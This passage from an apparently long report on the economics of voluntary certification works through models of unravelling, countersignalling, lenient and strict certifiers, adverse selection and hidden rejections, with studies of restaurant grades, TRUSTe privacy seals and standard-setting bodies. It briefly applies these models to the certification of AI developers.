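1 − c ÷ d.

If m = 0.5, d = 0.4 and c = 0.1, quality runs from 0.1 to 0.9. When no firm certifies, the price is 0.5, and every firm above 0.6 would gain by paying the fee. Once those firms certify, the price of uncertified firms falls to 0.35, and firms above 0.45 want to certify too. The uncertified price then falls to 0.275, which brings in firms above 0.375. The process ends with firms above 0.3 certified and an uncertified price of 0.2.

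| Average quality (m) | Uncertainty (d) | Range of quality | Lowest quality that certifies | Share that certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.6 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.55 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.85 | 33% |
| Any | 0.1 or less | | None | 0% |

The share of firms that certify depends on d and not on m, so better-regarded groups certify exactly as often as worse-regarded ones if buyers are equally unsure about both. When d is no larger than the fee, buyers underrate even the best firm by too little to make a certificate worthwhile.

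Many of the firms that certify would earn more if nobody could. With d at 0.4, a firm with a quality of 0.5 pays 0.1 for its certificate and keeps 0.4, though it would have earned 0.5 without certifiers. It still pays, because it would earn only 0.2 if it stayed silent. Only firms with a quality above 0.6 earn more than they would without certifiers, and they are half of those that certify. In this example the proportion is always half, whatever the values of d and c.

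Reputation doesn't affect the result because of several assumptions. First, a better reputation raises the whole range of quality without narrowing it, whereas in practice a long record usually does both. Second, the price rises one for one with expected quality. If buyers instead accepted only products they expected to be worth at least 0.7, a group between 0.75 and 1.05 would never need certificates, but the better firms in an equally varied group between 0.5 and 0.8 would. Third, the certificate is perfect, so buyers never attribute a pass to luck, but in the running example they did so with distrusted firms.

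Reputation matters again if there are only two types of firm. Suppose a good firm's product is worth 1 and a bad firm's is worth nothing, and a perfect certificate still costs 0.1. If buyers expect good firms to certify, a silent firm earns nothing, so good firms certify and keep 0.9. If buyers expect nobody to certify, a silent firm earns the prior. A good firm with a prior of 0.95 would then rather stay silent, but one with a prior of 0.5 would certify anyway. For priors above 0.9, both outcomes are stable, and buyers' expectations decide which one occurs. (A well-regarded firm might also stay silent on purpose, to show that it needs no certificate.)

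### Why unravelling stops short

Even when disclosure is free, some firms may have nothing to disclose. Asseyer and Weksler credit this point to Dye (1985), who showed that sellers with bad news can then hide among sellers with no news.

The share of firms that hide can be surprisingly large. In the earlier example, with firms worth between 0.1 and 0.9, suppose that certificates are free, a quarter of the firms have no evidence of their quality, and buyers can't tell which. The informed firms, which have evidence, disclose it if they are worth more than 0.37, and the other third stay silent. The silent firms are then an even mix of uninformed firms, worth 0.5 on average, and informed firms with poor results, worth 0.23 on average, so buyers pay 0.37 for their products. In general, if a share q of firms have no evidence, the share of informed firms that hide is √q ÷ (1 + √q). If only one firm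 in a hundred has no evidence, about 9% of the others still hide.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about witnesses. Listeners may be unsure both of the facts and of whether a witness knows them, so a witness who chooses to stay silent can be mistaken for one who doesn't know. Likewise, when buyers can't tell why a firm is uncertified, they can mistake a firm that chose not to look for a certifier for a firm that couldn't find one. An AI developer with no published evaluation may have refused one, never sought one, or failed to find an evaluator with time to do it, and outsiders can't tell which.

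The certifier may also profit from leaving part of the market uncertified, because the uninformed sellers in Asseyer and Weksler's model may prefer keeping a good to selling it cheaply. Suppose half of all goods are worth 1 to buyers and 0.8 to their owners, and the other half are worth nothing to anyone. If every owner gets a test, buyers pay nothing for an uncertified good. An owner who skips the test would keep the good, which is worth 0.4 on average, while testing brings in 0.5 on average, so owners will pay at most 0.1 for a test. Now suppose only a third of owners get the test and those with bad results conceal them. An uncertified good is then worth 0.4 to buyers on average. A tested owner gets 1 for a good item and 0.4 for a bad one, an average of 0.7, which is 0.3 more than an untested owner gets, and so will pay 0.3 for the test. The certifier earns the same total with a third as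 many tests.

Asseyer and Weksler show that a less detailed certificate can give the market more information, because the certifier then finds it profitable to certify everyone. They note that only about half of American municipal bonds carry a credit rating, which uses a scale of around 20 steps, while 96% of the American dishwasher market carries the simpler Energy Star label. The comparison fits their theory, but the two markets differ in many other ways.

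Milgrom considers buyers who can take in only a few facts. If a salesman has twenty pieces of data and the buyer can take in five, the salesman reports the best five, and a sceptical buyer assumes that the other fifteen are no better than the worst of those. The omissions don't prove that the fifteen are any worse than that, because even an honest salesman with an excellent product would have to leave fifteen out.

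All these explanations rely on an audience that thinks hard about what it hasn't been told. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted. Participants also stated their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react. Their expectations were right on average, so at least some senders were taking advantage of the receivers' credulity.

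In the example with the fee, fewer firms certify if some buyers ignore silence. Suppose half the buyers do so and pay 0.5 for any uncertified product, and a silent firm is equally likely to meet either kind of buyer. With d at 0.4 and c at 0.1, the price a silent firm can expect rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the share of firms that certify drops from 75% to 50%. Even if certification were free, a third of firms would stay silent.

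Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Feedback gives people a chance to learn that silence usually means bad news. Customers of AI developers seldom get feedback on qualities such as security, so they may be slow to become sceptical.

### When a certificate goes out of date

A firm's quality can change after an inspection, so buyers may expect it to renew its certificate, and they can draw a conclusion each time it doesn't. Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas (2018), in *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality*, model a firm whose quality is either high or low and which decides continuously whether to invest in it. At random moments, on average λ times a year, quality resets. It becomes high if the firm is investing and low if it isn't. Buyers see neither the quality nor the investment. The firm's reputation p, which is the probability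 they give to its quality being high, changes at the rate

λ(a − p),

where a is 1 if they think the firm is investing and 0 if they think it isn't. A certificate costs a fee, reveals current quality exactly, and puts the reputation of a high-quality firm back to 1.

Suppose first that everyone's expectations depend only on the firm's current reputation. After the firm certifies, its reputation drifts down to a level at which buyers expect a high-quality firm to renew. If the firm doesn't renew, buyers conclude that its quality has dropped, and its reputation falls to zero. The firm has no reason to invest between certificates. If buyers believed it was investing, its reputation would never fall to the renewal level, so it would never need to certify, and without inspections it would gain nothing by investing.

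Buyers can expect a firm to renew its certification at many levels of reputation. If they expect renewal very often, fees use up almost everything the firm gains from being good, which Marinovic and colleagues call an over-certification trap. A firm can't easily escape by waiting longer to renew, because buyers can't tell a good firm that is saving on fees from one whose quality has dropped.

The table shows the size of the problem, using the values from Marinovic and colleagues' own illustration and assuming that time is in years. A firm with a perfect reputation earns 1 a year, investing costs 0.1 a year, λ is 0.5, and the interest rate is 5%. The table compares the firm's best outcome when expectations depend only on reputation with its best outcome under an industry standard that fixes the renewal dates. The firm's value is its discounted future profit just after it has certified.

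| | Fee of 0.1 | Fee of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal without a standard | Every 6 weeks | Every 8 months |
| Value of the firm without a standard | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Renewal under the best standard | Every 8.2 years | Every 8.0 years |
| Value of the firm under the best standard | 17.8 | 17.0 |

If certification were impossible, a firm that buyers knew to be good at the start would be worth 1.8, more than in either case without a standard. A lower fee leaves the firm worse off. When the fee drops from 0.5 to 0.1, buyers expect renewal about six times as often, and the firm's annual spending on certificates rises from about 0.74 to 0.86 for as long as its quality stays high. A certifier whose inspections cost it little therefore has a reason to keep its fee low.

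An industry standard helps by announcing when a good firm should renew, so that buyers draw no conclusion from silence between those dates. If the interval is too short, fees reduce the value of a good reputation and weaken the incentive to invest. If it is too long, a newly certified firm can neglect quality for a while, because quality has time to recover before the next inspection. Under the best standard, the firm always invests, since missing a renewal would permanently exclude it from the scheme.

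The best standard is different for new firms. When fees are low, it lets a new firm that fails to certify try again as often as it needs. When fees are high and quality is easy to improve, it may allow only one attempt. This gives the firm a stronger incentive to invest, but sometimes shuts out one that made the right investments and was unlucky.

The large gap in the table depends on the assumption that a firm which invests fully never loses its quality. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that if quality could fall despite full investment, firms would also invest steadily in some outcomes without a standard. They argue that the trap would remain even if buyers also had other news about the firm. But their model leaves out customer reviews and warranties, so it fits best where buyers have little other information about quality.

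Some real schemes have features like those of the model. American health insurers that seek accreditation from the National Committee for Quality Assurance pay $30,000 to $100,000, depending partly on size, for a certificate that lasts three years. American medical specialty boards began requiring doctors to recertify every ten years in 1990. When the boards shortened this to every two to five years in 2014, more than 20,000 doctors signed a petition to go back. Nearly three quarters of American doctors held a board certificate, though certification was voluntary. The protest fits the over-certification trap, but the doctors also had a separate complaint, that the boards were using a monopoly to charge exorbitant fees.

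Marinovic and colleagues also point to the ISO 9000 standards for quality management, under which more than a million organisations hold certificates. Scott Dalgleish, writing in *Quality Magazine* in 2005, complained of the scheme's "inordinate and often unnecessary paperwork burden" and said that firms stayed registered because almost all their big customers required it. This fits the view that firms certify to avoid the penalty for silence, although customers may require a certificate without drawing any conclusion about quality from its absence.

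## The view that well-regarded firms do better without certification

If buyers take the lack of a certificate as a sign of poor quality, even an excellent firm has to pay for one. But buyers often have other information about a firm, such as reviews or references, and an excellent firm can expect that information to be favourable. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, show that such a firm may do better without the certificate, because having one would make it look like a middling firm. They call this countersignalling. Middling firms certify so that buyers can tell them from bad ones, while the best firms abstain because their record already shows they aren't bad.

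### Why the best firms abstain

Suppose high firms make products worth 1 to buyers, middling firms make products worth 0.7, and low firms make products worth nothing. Buyers see a public record for each firm, which is good for every high firm, half of the middling firms and no low firm. A firm must decide whether to certify before it learns how its record will look to buyers. The certificate costs 0.1, and low firms cannot pass the test.

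Suppose buyers expect only middling firms to certify. They will then pay 0.7 for a certified firm's product. If an uncertified firm has a good record, they assume it is high-quality and pay 1. If it has a bad record, they assume it is low-quality and pay nothing.

| Type of firm | Earns with a certificate | Earns without one |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.6 | 1 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.5 on average |
| Low | Cannot pass | 0 |

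Every firm does what buyers expect, so the outcome is stable. Without a certificate, a middling firm would have an even chance of earning 1 or nothing, so it pays the fee. A high-quality firm does not run that risk, and a certificate would only make buyers take it for a middling firm.

The high firm would go without a certificate even if it were free. It would earn only 0.7 with one, so someone would have to pay it more than 0.3 to certify. Feltovich and colleagues make the same point about job applicants who can mention their good school grades in an interview. The strongest applicants, worth 900 to an employer, would keep quiet even if mentioning their grades earned them a bonus of almost 200.

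Countersignalling fails if too many middling firms have good public records. Suppose 80% of them do instead of half. A middling firm without a certificate now earns 0.8 on average, which is more than the 0.6 it earns with one, so it stops certifying. At a fee of 0.1, this happens once more than 60% of middling firms have good records. Buyers can then no longer tell a high firm from a middling firm with a good record. If there are equal numbers of each type and nobody certifies, an uncertified product from a firm with a good record is worth 0.87 on average, so high firms earn 0.87 instead of the 1 they earned when middling firms certified.

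Middling firms also stop certifying if the certificate becomes too expensive or too hard to get. Feltovich and colleagues point out that the best types may then have to start signalling. Suppose the test becomes so hard that only high firms pass. A certified product then sells for 1. Buyers who expect high firms to certify will assume that an uncertified firm with a good record is middling and pay it 0.7. High firms therefore certify and keep 0.9 after paying for the certificate. A certifier that wants the best firms as customers may therefore need a test that middling firms fail.

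The argument also requires firms to be unsure what buyers know about them. If a medium-quality firm knew that buyers had seen a good record, it would skip the certificate to pass for a high-quality firm, and buyers could no longer recognize high-quality firms by their lack of a certificate.

The group of top types that abstains may be very small. In one numerical example, Feltovich and colleagues spread quality evenly from 0 to 1, give buyers a separate reading of it with a standard deviation of 0.25, and make signals much cheaper for better types. Types between about 0.52 and 0.96 signal, while those below 0.52 and the top 4% abstain.

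### Whether people countersignal in the laboratory

Countersignalling is more complicated than signalling, so Feltovich and colleagues tested whether people could learn to do it. In 1995 they ran eight sessions with groups of sixteen, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, participants drew slips that made them high, middling or low students, worth 900, 700 or 400 to an employer, and then chose a good or bad grade. A good grade cost low students 350 and middling students 25, but gave high students a bonus of 25. Each slip also held a sealed test result, which the student could open only after choosing a grade. A computer played the employers and paid each student the average worth of all students with the same grade and test result.

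In four of the sessions, high students always passed the test, middling students passed half the time and low students never did. In theory, high students in these sessions should choose bad grades and give up their bonus. In the other four sessions, every student had an even chance of passing, so employers could learn nothing from the result, and in theory high students should choose good grades.

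High students chose good grades 98% of the time over the first three rounds in both sets of sessions. In rounds 10 to 12, they did so 95% of the time when the test was uninformative but only 56% of the time when it was informative. In the last round, 9 of the 16 high students in the informative sessions countersignalled, compared with 1 of 12 in the uninformative sessions.

The direction of the change supports the theory, but nearly half of the high students never reached the predicted behaviour. One reason is that middling students in the informative sessions chose good grades only 75% of the time. If the other high students all have good grades, a high student gains by switching to a bad grade only when at least seven of the eight middling students have good grades. This happened in only 18 of 48 rounds. The informative sessions also differed from one another, with high students choosing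 good grades 58% of the time in one and 96% in another.

Because a computer set the wages, the experiment tested whether people can send a countersignal but not whether anyone would recognize one. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, which suggests that receivers might find it difficult to recognize a countersignal.

### Restaurants that decline a grade

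Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, looked for countersignalling among restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona. The county inspects restaurants without warning. In October 2011 inspectors began asking the manager, before each routine inspection, whether the restaurant wanted a letter grade from A to D, which the county would post online. If the manager declines, the county's website lists the restaurant as "not participating" but still publishes any violations found, so a determined reader can work out the grade.

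Grades are free, yet restaurants accepted them at only 58% of inspections up to March 2013. Restaurants with better results accepted more often, at a rate of 66% for those that earned an A, 49% for a B and 30% for the rest. Bederson and colleagues worked out the grades of restaurants that declined. Among restaurants that earned an A, however, those with better results accepted less often. The table uses each restaurant's most recent inspection.

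| Inspection result | Share that accepted a grade |
|---|---|
| A, no violations | 60% |
| A, one to three minor violations | 67% |
| B, fewer violations | 47% |
| B, more violations | 42% |
| C or D, fewer violations | 30% |
| C or D, more violations | 23% |

Bederson and colleagues still found a gap of about 5 percentage points between the two groups of A restaurants after controlling for whether a restaurant belonged to a chain or appeared on Yelp. Managers chose before the inspection, so they could not be sure of the result, but cleanliness tends to persist. A restaurant that earned an A at one inspection had a 73% chance of earning another at the next.

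Countersignalling requires a second source of information, and Bederson and colleagues suggest that Yelp provides it. Among A restaurants listed there, 46% of those that declined a grade had more than 60 reviews, compared with 23% of those that accepted one. In a regression on listed restaurants, those with no violations were about 22 percentage points less likely to accept a grade if they had that many reviews, while A restaurants with minor violations were about 5 points more likely. The number of reviews made little difference for B restaurants. Bederson and colleagues take this as evidence that restaurants don't decline simply because diners already know they are good, since well-known B restaurants would then decline more often too.

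The evidence fits countersignalling at the top of the range, but the effect is modest. In the three-type example no high firm certifies, whereas most of the cleanest restaurants in Maricopa did accept a grade. The two groups of A restaurants also differ by at most three minor violations, which diners may not care about. About 62% of all inspections earned an A, compared with 49% of those where the restaurant had declined a grade, so a diner who knew only that a restaurant had declined should still have thought slightly less of it.

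The study did not measure what diners concluded from a missing grade. The Phoenix New Times has told its readers that restaurants confident in their cleanliness may opt in to display a green A. Diners who believe that will take a missing grade as a sign that the restaurant lacks confidence, the opposite of what a countersignalling restaurant intends.

### When silence does not look like confidence

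A countersignal works only if buyers expect the best firms to stay silent. Suppose the three-type example has equal numbers of each type, and the public record is now sometimes wrong. It is good for 90% of high firms, 10% of low firms and, as before, half of middling firms. Two outcomes are then stable.

| Average earnings after the fee | High firms | Middling firms | Low firms |
|---|---|---|---|
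| Only middling firms certify | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| High and middling firms certify | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0 |

If buyers expect high-quality firms to certify, they assume every uncertified firm is low-quality, however good its record. A high-quality firm that dropped its certificate would earn nothing, so it keeps paying for certification, even though it would earn more if everyone expected it not to certify.

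Buyers cannot rule out this second outcome when some low firms have good records by luck, because an uncertified firm with a good record may be one of them. If the record were never wrong, buyers would know that such a firm was not low. They would also know that a middling firm would not have risked going uncertified, so the firm would have to be high.

Feltovich and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their general model. An ordinary signalling outcome always exists and survives the standard rules for discarding implausible outcomes. In other possible outcomes, some high types signal and others don't, or a still better type starts signalling again to distinguish itself from those who countersignal. The theory therefore shows that an excellent firm may rationally skip certification, but it doesn't predict that the firm will.

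Firms with something to hide also avoid certification. If one record in ten is wrong, a high-quality firm still gains by abstaining when there are four low-quality firms for every high-quality one, earning about 0.63 compared with 0.6 from certifying. When there are five, it does better to certify, because abstaining earns it only 0.58. Too many of the uncertified firms with good records are then low-quality firms whose records are wrong.

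Countersignalling also depends on a record that buyers trust and the firm did not write itself. An excellent newcomer has no such record, so buyers will take it for a low-quality firm unless it certifies. It must therefore certify and accept the price of a middling firm. The record must also cover the quality in question. An AI developer's reputation for capable models gives outsiders little reason to believe that its security is good, because they cannot judge security by using the models.

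### Choosing a lenient certifier

A well-regarded firm can also choose a certifier that is easy to please. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how the sponsor of an idea or product, such as an author, a bond issuer or the owner of a technology, picks a certifier to persuade potential users of its worth. Some certifiers care mainly about users, while others give more weight to the sponsor's profit. Users know which kind a certifier is, and they discount an endorsement from one that favours the sponsor.

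Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model in terms of technical standards. Users know how strong a proposed technology looks on public evidence, but neither they nor the sponsor knows its hidden quality. The sponsor chooses a certifier and decides what concessions to offer users, such as free patent licenses. The certifier then learns the hidden quality and endorses the technology if the users' benefit, plus some weight times the sponsor's profit, is at least zero. Users adopt an endorsed technology if they expect to benefit from it.

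Suppose hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and users' benefit is the technology's public strength plus its hidden quality plus the concession. If users adopt the technology, the sponsor earns 10 minus half the square of the concession. The table shows the best choices for two sponsors.

| | Stronger technology | Weaker technology |
|---|---|---|
| Public strength | −1.5 | −8 |
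| Concession | 1 | 2 |
| Certifier's weight on the sponsor's profit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest hidden quality endorsed | −9 | 2 |
| Chance of endorsement | 95% | 40% |
| Sponsor's average profit | 9.0 | 3.2 |

The stronger technology's certifier almost always endorses it, so an endorsement raises its expected hidden quality only from 0 to 0.5. That small increase is enough to bring users' expected benefit up to zero. A stricter certifier with a weight of 0.5 would endorse the technology only 71% of the time, and users would be no more likely to adopt it after an endorsement.

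The weaker technology cannot use the friendly certifier. With the same concession of 2, that certifier would endorse the technology whenever its hidden quality was above −2, so an endorsed technology would have an average hidden quality of 4. Users would still expect to lose by adopting it, so they would ignore the endorsement. The sponsor has to find a stricter certifier and make a larger concession to users. A technology with a public strength of zero or better needs no certifier, because users will adopt it on the public evidence.

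The difference between the two sponsors' certifiers depends on the kind of concession. If the concession is a lower royalty, which costs the sponsor exactly what users save, any sponsor that still charges a royalty chooses a certifier with a weight of 1, so the sponsor of the weaker technology differs only in charging a lower royalty.

Lerner and Tirole's sponsors choose a lenient certifier because the public already thinks well enough of the product. This choice is not a countersignal, since the sponsors don't know the product's hidden quality and their choice reveals nothing about it. Feltovich and colleagues instead assume that firms know their own quality, so abstaining can reveal it.

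Competition can limit this freedom. Banerjee and colleagues model two equally regarded firms that compete for one buyer, each choosing how hard a test to take before it knows its own quality. The firms tend to choose tests that are too hard. Removing the hardest fifth of tests would make the buyer choose the worse product less often, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A sponsor with no close rival can use a lenient certifier more safely than one whose competitor might pass a harder test.

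Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 standard-setting organisations, through which companies agree on common technical specifications. Some are small, invitation-only groups that can reach agreement quickly. Others are slower and open to anyone, and observers often consider their approval more convincing. Chiao and colleagues collected the organisations' rules from websites, records, surveys and interviews, and judged how far each favoured technology sponsors over users.

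The organisations that were friendlier to sponsors demanded smaller concessions, as the model predicts, and this held when Chiao and colleagues compared organisations within the same industry. Friendlier organisations were also more common in mature technical fields. Chiao and colleagues suggest that maturity is a proxy for how attractive a standard is, which would support the prediction that better products go to more lenient certifiers.

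The evidence on concessions is stronger than the evidence on quality. A mature field may have friendlier organisations for other reasons, for example because a few established companies founded them. The data also cover organisations' rules rather than individual sponsors' choices, so they cannot show whether a sponsor with better technology picked a more lenient body than a rival with worse technology.

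The link between friendliness and concessions was much stronger in fields with many organisations than in fields with few. Chiao and colleagues had predicted this by extending the model. When sponsors have few certifiers to choose from, a strict one may ask for little to attract strong technologies, and a friendly one may demand large concessions so that users will accept the weak technologies it endorses.

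## The view that a certificate can mean little, or count against the firm

A well-regarded firm can use a lenient certifier because buyers need little extra persuasion. But lenient certifiers also attract firms with something to hide, and buyers often can't tell the two kinds of firm apart. Sceptics argue that a certificate's value therefore depends on which firms apply for it and on who chooses and pays the certifier.

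### Who applies

In the running example, 90% of good firms and 30% of bad firms pass, so a pass raises the probability that a firm is good from 0.5 to 0.75. If the certifier relaxes its test so that 60% of bad firms pass, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 and a pass raises that probability only to 0.6.

This assumes that good and bad firms are equally likely to apply. Suppose instead that 60% of bad firms apply but only 30% of good ones do. Out of a thousand firms, half of them good, 150 good firms apply and 135 pass, while 300 bad firms apply and 180 pass. Only 43% of the 315 certified firms are good, compared with 53% of the 685 uncertified ones. Customers who knew this would trust a firm less if it had a certificate.

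| Belief after a certificate | 30% of bad firms pass | 60% of bad firms pass |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad firms equally likely to apply | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Bad firms twice as likely to apply | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Adverse selection occurs when an offer mainly attracts the worst applicants. If the test is strict, a certificate can still be informative despite some adverse selection. If 30% of bad firms pass, the certificate becomes worthless only when bad firms are at least three times as likely to apply as good firms. If 60% pass, it becomes worthless when they are one and a half times as likely to apply.

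If all customers knew that a certificate was worthless, no firm would pay for it. But some customers may trust it. Suppose one customer in five believes that a certificate raises the probability that a firm is good from 0.5 to 0.75, and the rest ignore it. If each customer pays $100 times the probability they assign to the firm being good, the certificate brings in an average of $5 per customer, and firms will keep buying it at any price below that.

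### A privacy seal on untrustworthy websites

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that TRUSTe's privacy seal counted against the websites that held it. TRUSTe sold the seal for up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay displayed it, and in 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

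Edelman took about half a million of the most popular websites, according to a large American internet provider, and checked which were on TRUSTe's list of members. He judged whether a site was trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed, and it installed every program a site offered on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for a rival seal, BBBOnLine.

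| | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal, so the seal's likelihood ratio for trustworthiness was about 0.45. A visitor who knew these figures would have lowered their estimate of the chance that a site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6% on seeing the seal. Most certified sites were harmless, but visitors would have been slightly safer choosing sites without the seal.

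Sites with many features can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways, and they may also be more likely to seek a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant. It also held when he controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org.

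TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments of their practices. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and had not required a change at any member site in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better, but with only three untrustworthy sites among them, the difference was not statistically significant. Its checks were slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the privacy scheme to new applicants.

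Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's early members gave its seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites then exploited while users were slow to notice. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. He applied recent ratings to the earlier membership lists, so the trend reflects less trustworthy sites joining later, not members' behaviour deteriorating.

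Edelman saw which sites held a seal but not which had applied, so his study can't separate the two causes in the worked example. Untrustworthy sites may have applied more often, passed more easily, or both. SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as heavy emailing and bundled advertising software, so a site could follow the rules and still count as untrustworthy. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users care about these things. TRUSTe disputed his method and said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating sites as untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four sites he had named had left the scheme and that it had listed a third by mistake.

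### Why a certifier may reveal very little

A certifier can profit from a lenient test even when every buyer is rational. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) finds that in many settings a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and that it can still capture much of the gain from trade.

In the earlier example of unravelling, five firms had products worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. Suppose the only certifier passes every product worth at least $20, and buyers assume that any uncertified product is worth $20. Buyers will pay $60, the average value, for a certified product, so each firm will pay up to $40 for a certificate. The certifier collects $200 and buyers learn nothing. It could earn at most $90 by reporting exact values, charging $30 each to the three best firms. The $40 firm would not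 pay $30 to prove its value, because it can sell its product uncertified for $30.

The scheme works only if buyers are suspicious of uncertified products and firms have no other certifier. If a rival offered exact reports for $50, the firm with the $100 product would switch and keep $50 instead of $20. The average value of the products left with the first certifier would then fall, and the next-best firm would have a reason to leave too. Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

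A monopoly certifier may have to reveal more if firms choose how much to spend on quality, because a certificate that everyone can get gives them no reason to spend. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, the certifier's best policy is then to issue noisy signals of quality. *Test Design* finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. It also finds that a monopolist sets a higher standard and tests fewer sellers than a competitive market would. The models differ on whether market power lowers the standard, but in each the certifier withholds detail that buyers could have used.

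Certifiers withhold detail in practice. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratories typically keeps exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label shows its energy use.

### Rejections that buyers never see

A firm that fails one test may be able to try elsewhere without buyers finding out. Suppose three certifiers each run the test from the running example independently and announce only passes. A bad firm that is willing to try all three has a 66% chance of getting at least one certificate, and a good firm is almost certain to get one. A certificate then raises buyers' belief that the firm is good from 0.5 to only 0.6, about as much as a pass on a single test that 60% of bad firms pass.

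Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, ask why most certifiers keep rejections secret. Academic journals, for example, don't publish lists of rejected papers. A bond issuer that dislikes a proposed credit rating has sometimes been able to pay the agency a "break-up fee", and the rating might then never appear.

In their model, sellers don't know how good their products are. A strict certifier passes only high-quality products, while a lenient one also passes low-quality ones and rejects only those that nobody would want. Suppose half of the acceptable products are high-quality and worth $100 to buyers, and the other half are worth $40. A seller that the strict certifier rejects can go to the lenient one, but the delay costs it 10% of the price.

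If every seller goes straight to the lenient certifier, each earns the average of $70. A seller that secretly tries the strict certifier first averages $81.50, because it has an even chance of earning $100 and otherwise still sells for $70, which is worth $63 after the delay. But once every seller does this, buyers realize that products with the lenient certificate are the strict certifier's rejects and pay only $40 for them. Sellers then average $68, less than the $70 they would earn if they all went straight to the lenient certifier. No seller gains by doing so alone, because buyers would pay it only $40 too.

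If the strict certifier had to publish rejections, a seller that tried it first would average $68, less than the $70 from the lenient certifier. All sellers would then go to the lenient certifier and be slightly better off, but buyers could no longer tell high-quality products from low-quality ones. Farhi and colleagues find that a transparency rule never hurts sellers as a group in the model, but that it can help or harm buyers. They add that the case for such a rule would be stronger if buyers were naive.

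The strict certifier has its own reason to keep rejections secret. If it does so and has no competitors in strict testing, it can charge up to $11.50, the amount a seller expects to gain by applying when the other sellers go to the lenient certifier. If it published rejections, no seller would apply, even for free.

Farhi and colleagues conclude that certifiers hide rejections because sellers choose the certifier. In their model, certifiers do this even when buyers pay. Rejections are more likely to be visible where buyers choose the certifier. American colleges, for example, decide which entrance exams to accept, and for years the SAT sent them all of an applicant's scores. In 2009 its owner began letting students choose which scores to send, as the competing ACT already did.

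### When competing sellers gain from a less accurate test

Sellers may also prefer an inaccurate test because it weakens price competition. When an accurate test shows that two products are equally good, buyers choose the cheaper one, so the sellers undercut each other. An inaccurate test may certify only one of them, which lets its seller charge more.

Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, model certification with two sellers. If buyers care only about average quality, accurate certification is always more profitable, because an unreliable certificate is worth too little to them. This can change if buyers are loss-averse, meaning they especially dislike getting a product that is worse than they expected. They avoid the uncertified product because its quality is uncertain, which keeps up the price of the certified one.

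In their example, two thirds of sellers have a product worth 3 and the rest have one worth 1. Only sellers with good products apply for a certificate, and a seller makes money only when it has a certificate and its rival does not. With a perfect test, a given seller has the only certificate 22% of the time and can charge 2 more than its rival, so it earns 0.44 on average before the fee. If the test is right 60% of the time and otherwise gives a random result, the seller has the only certificate 24% of the time and can charge 1.91 more, so it earns 0.47. If buyers were not loss averse, it could charge only 1.58 more and would earn 0.39.

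Shapiro and Vu tested the idea with 152 students in Vietnam, in groups of two sellers and two buyers. When quality ranged from 80 to 100, sellers earned an average of 64 with the inaccurate test and 46 with the accurate one. When it ranged from 50 to 100, they earned 45 and 43. Buyers earned significantly less with the inaccurate test in both cases, and buyers and sellers together earned less than with no certification.

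The experiment doesn't establish that loss aversion was the cause. Shapiro and Vu suggest that buyers' differing opinions about uncertain products also reduced competition. Sellers spent more on certificates when the test was accurate. The experimenters set the test's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether sellers would choose a worse certifier if they could. But it suggests that sellers of similar products have little reason to demand a better one.

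### Developers who choose and pay their own certifier

Several proposals for governing AI would have the government license private organisations that compete to certify developers, and some American states have taken up versions of this idea. Weil (2026), a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that such schemes would weaken the standard.

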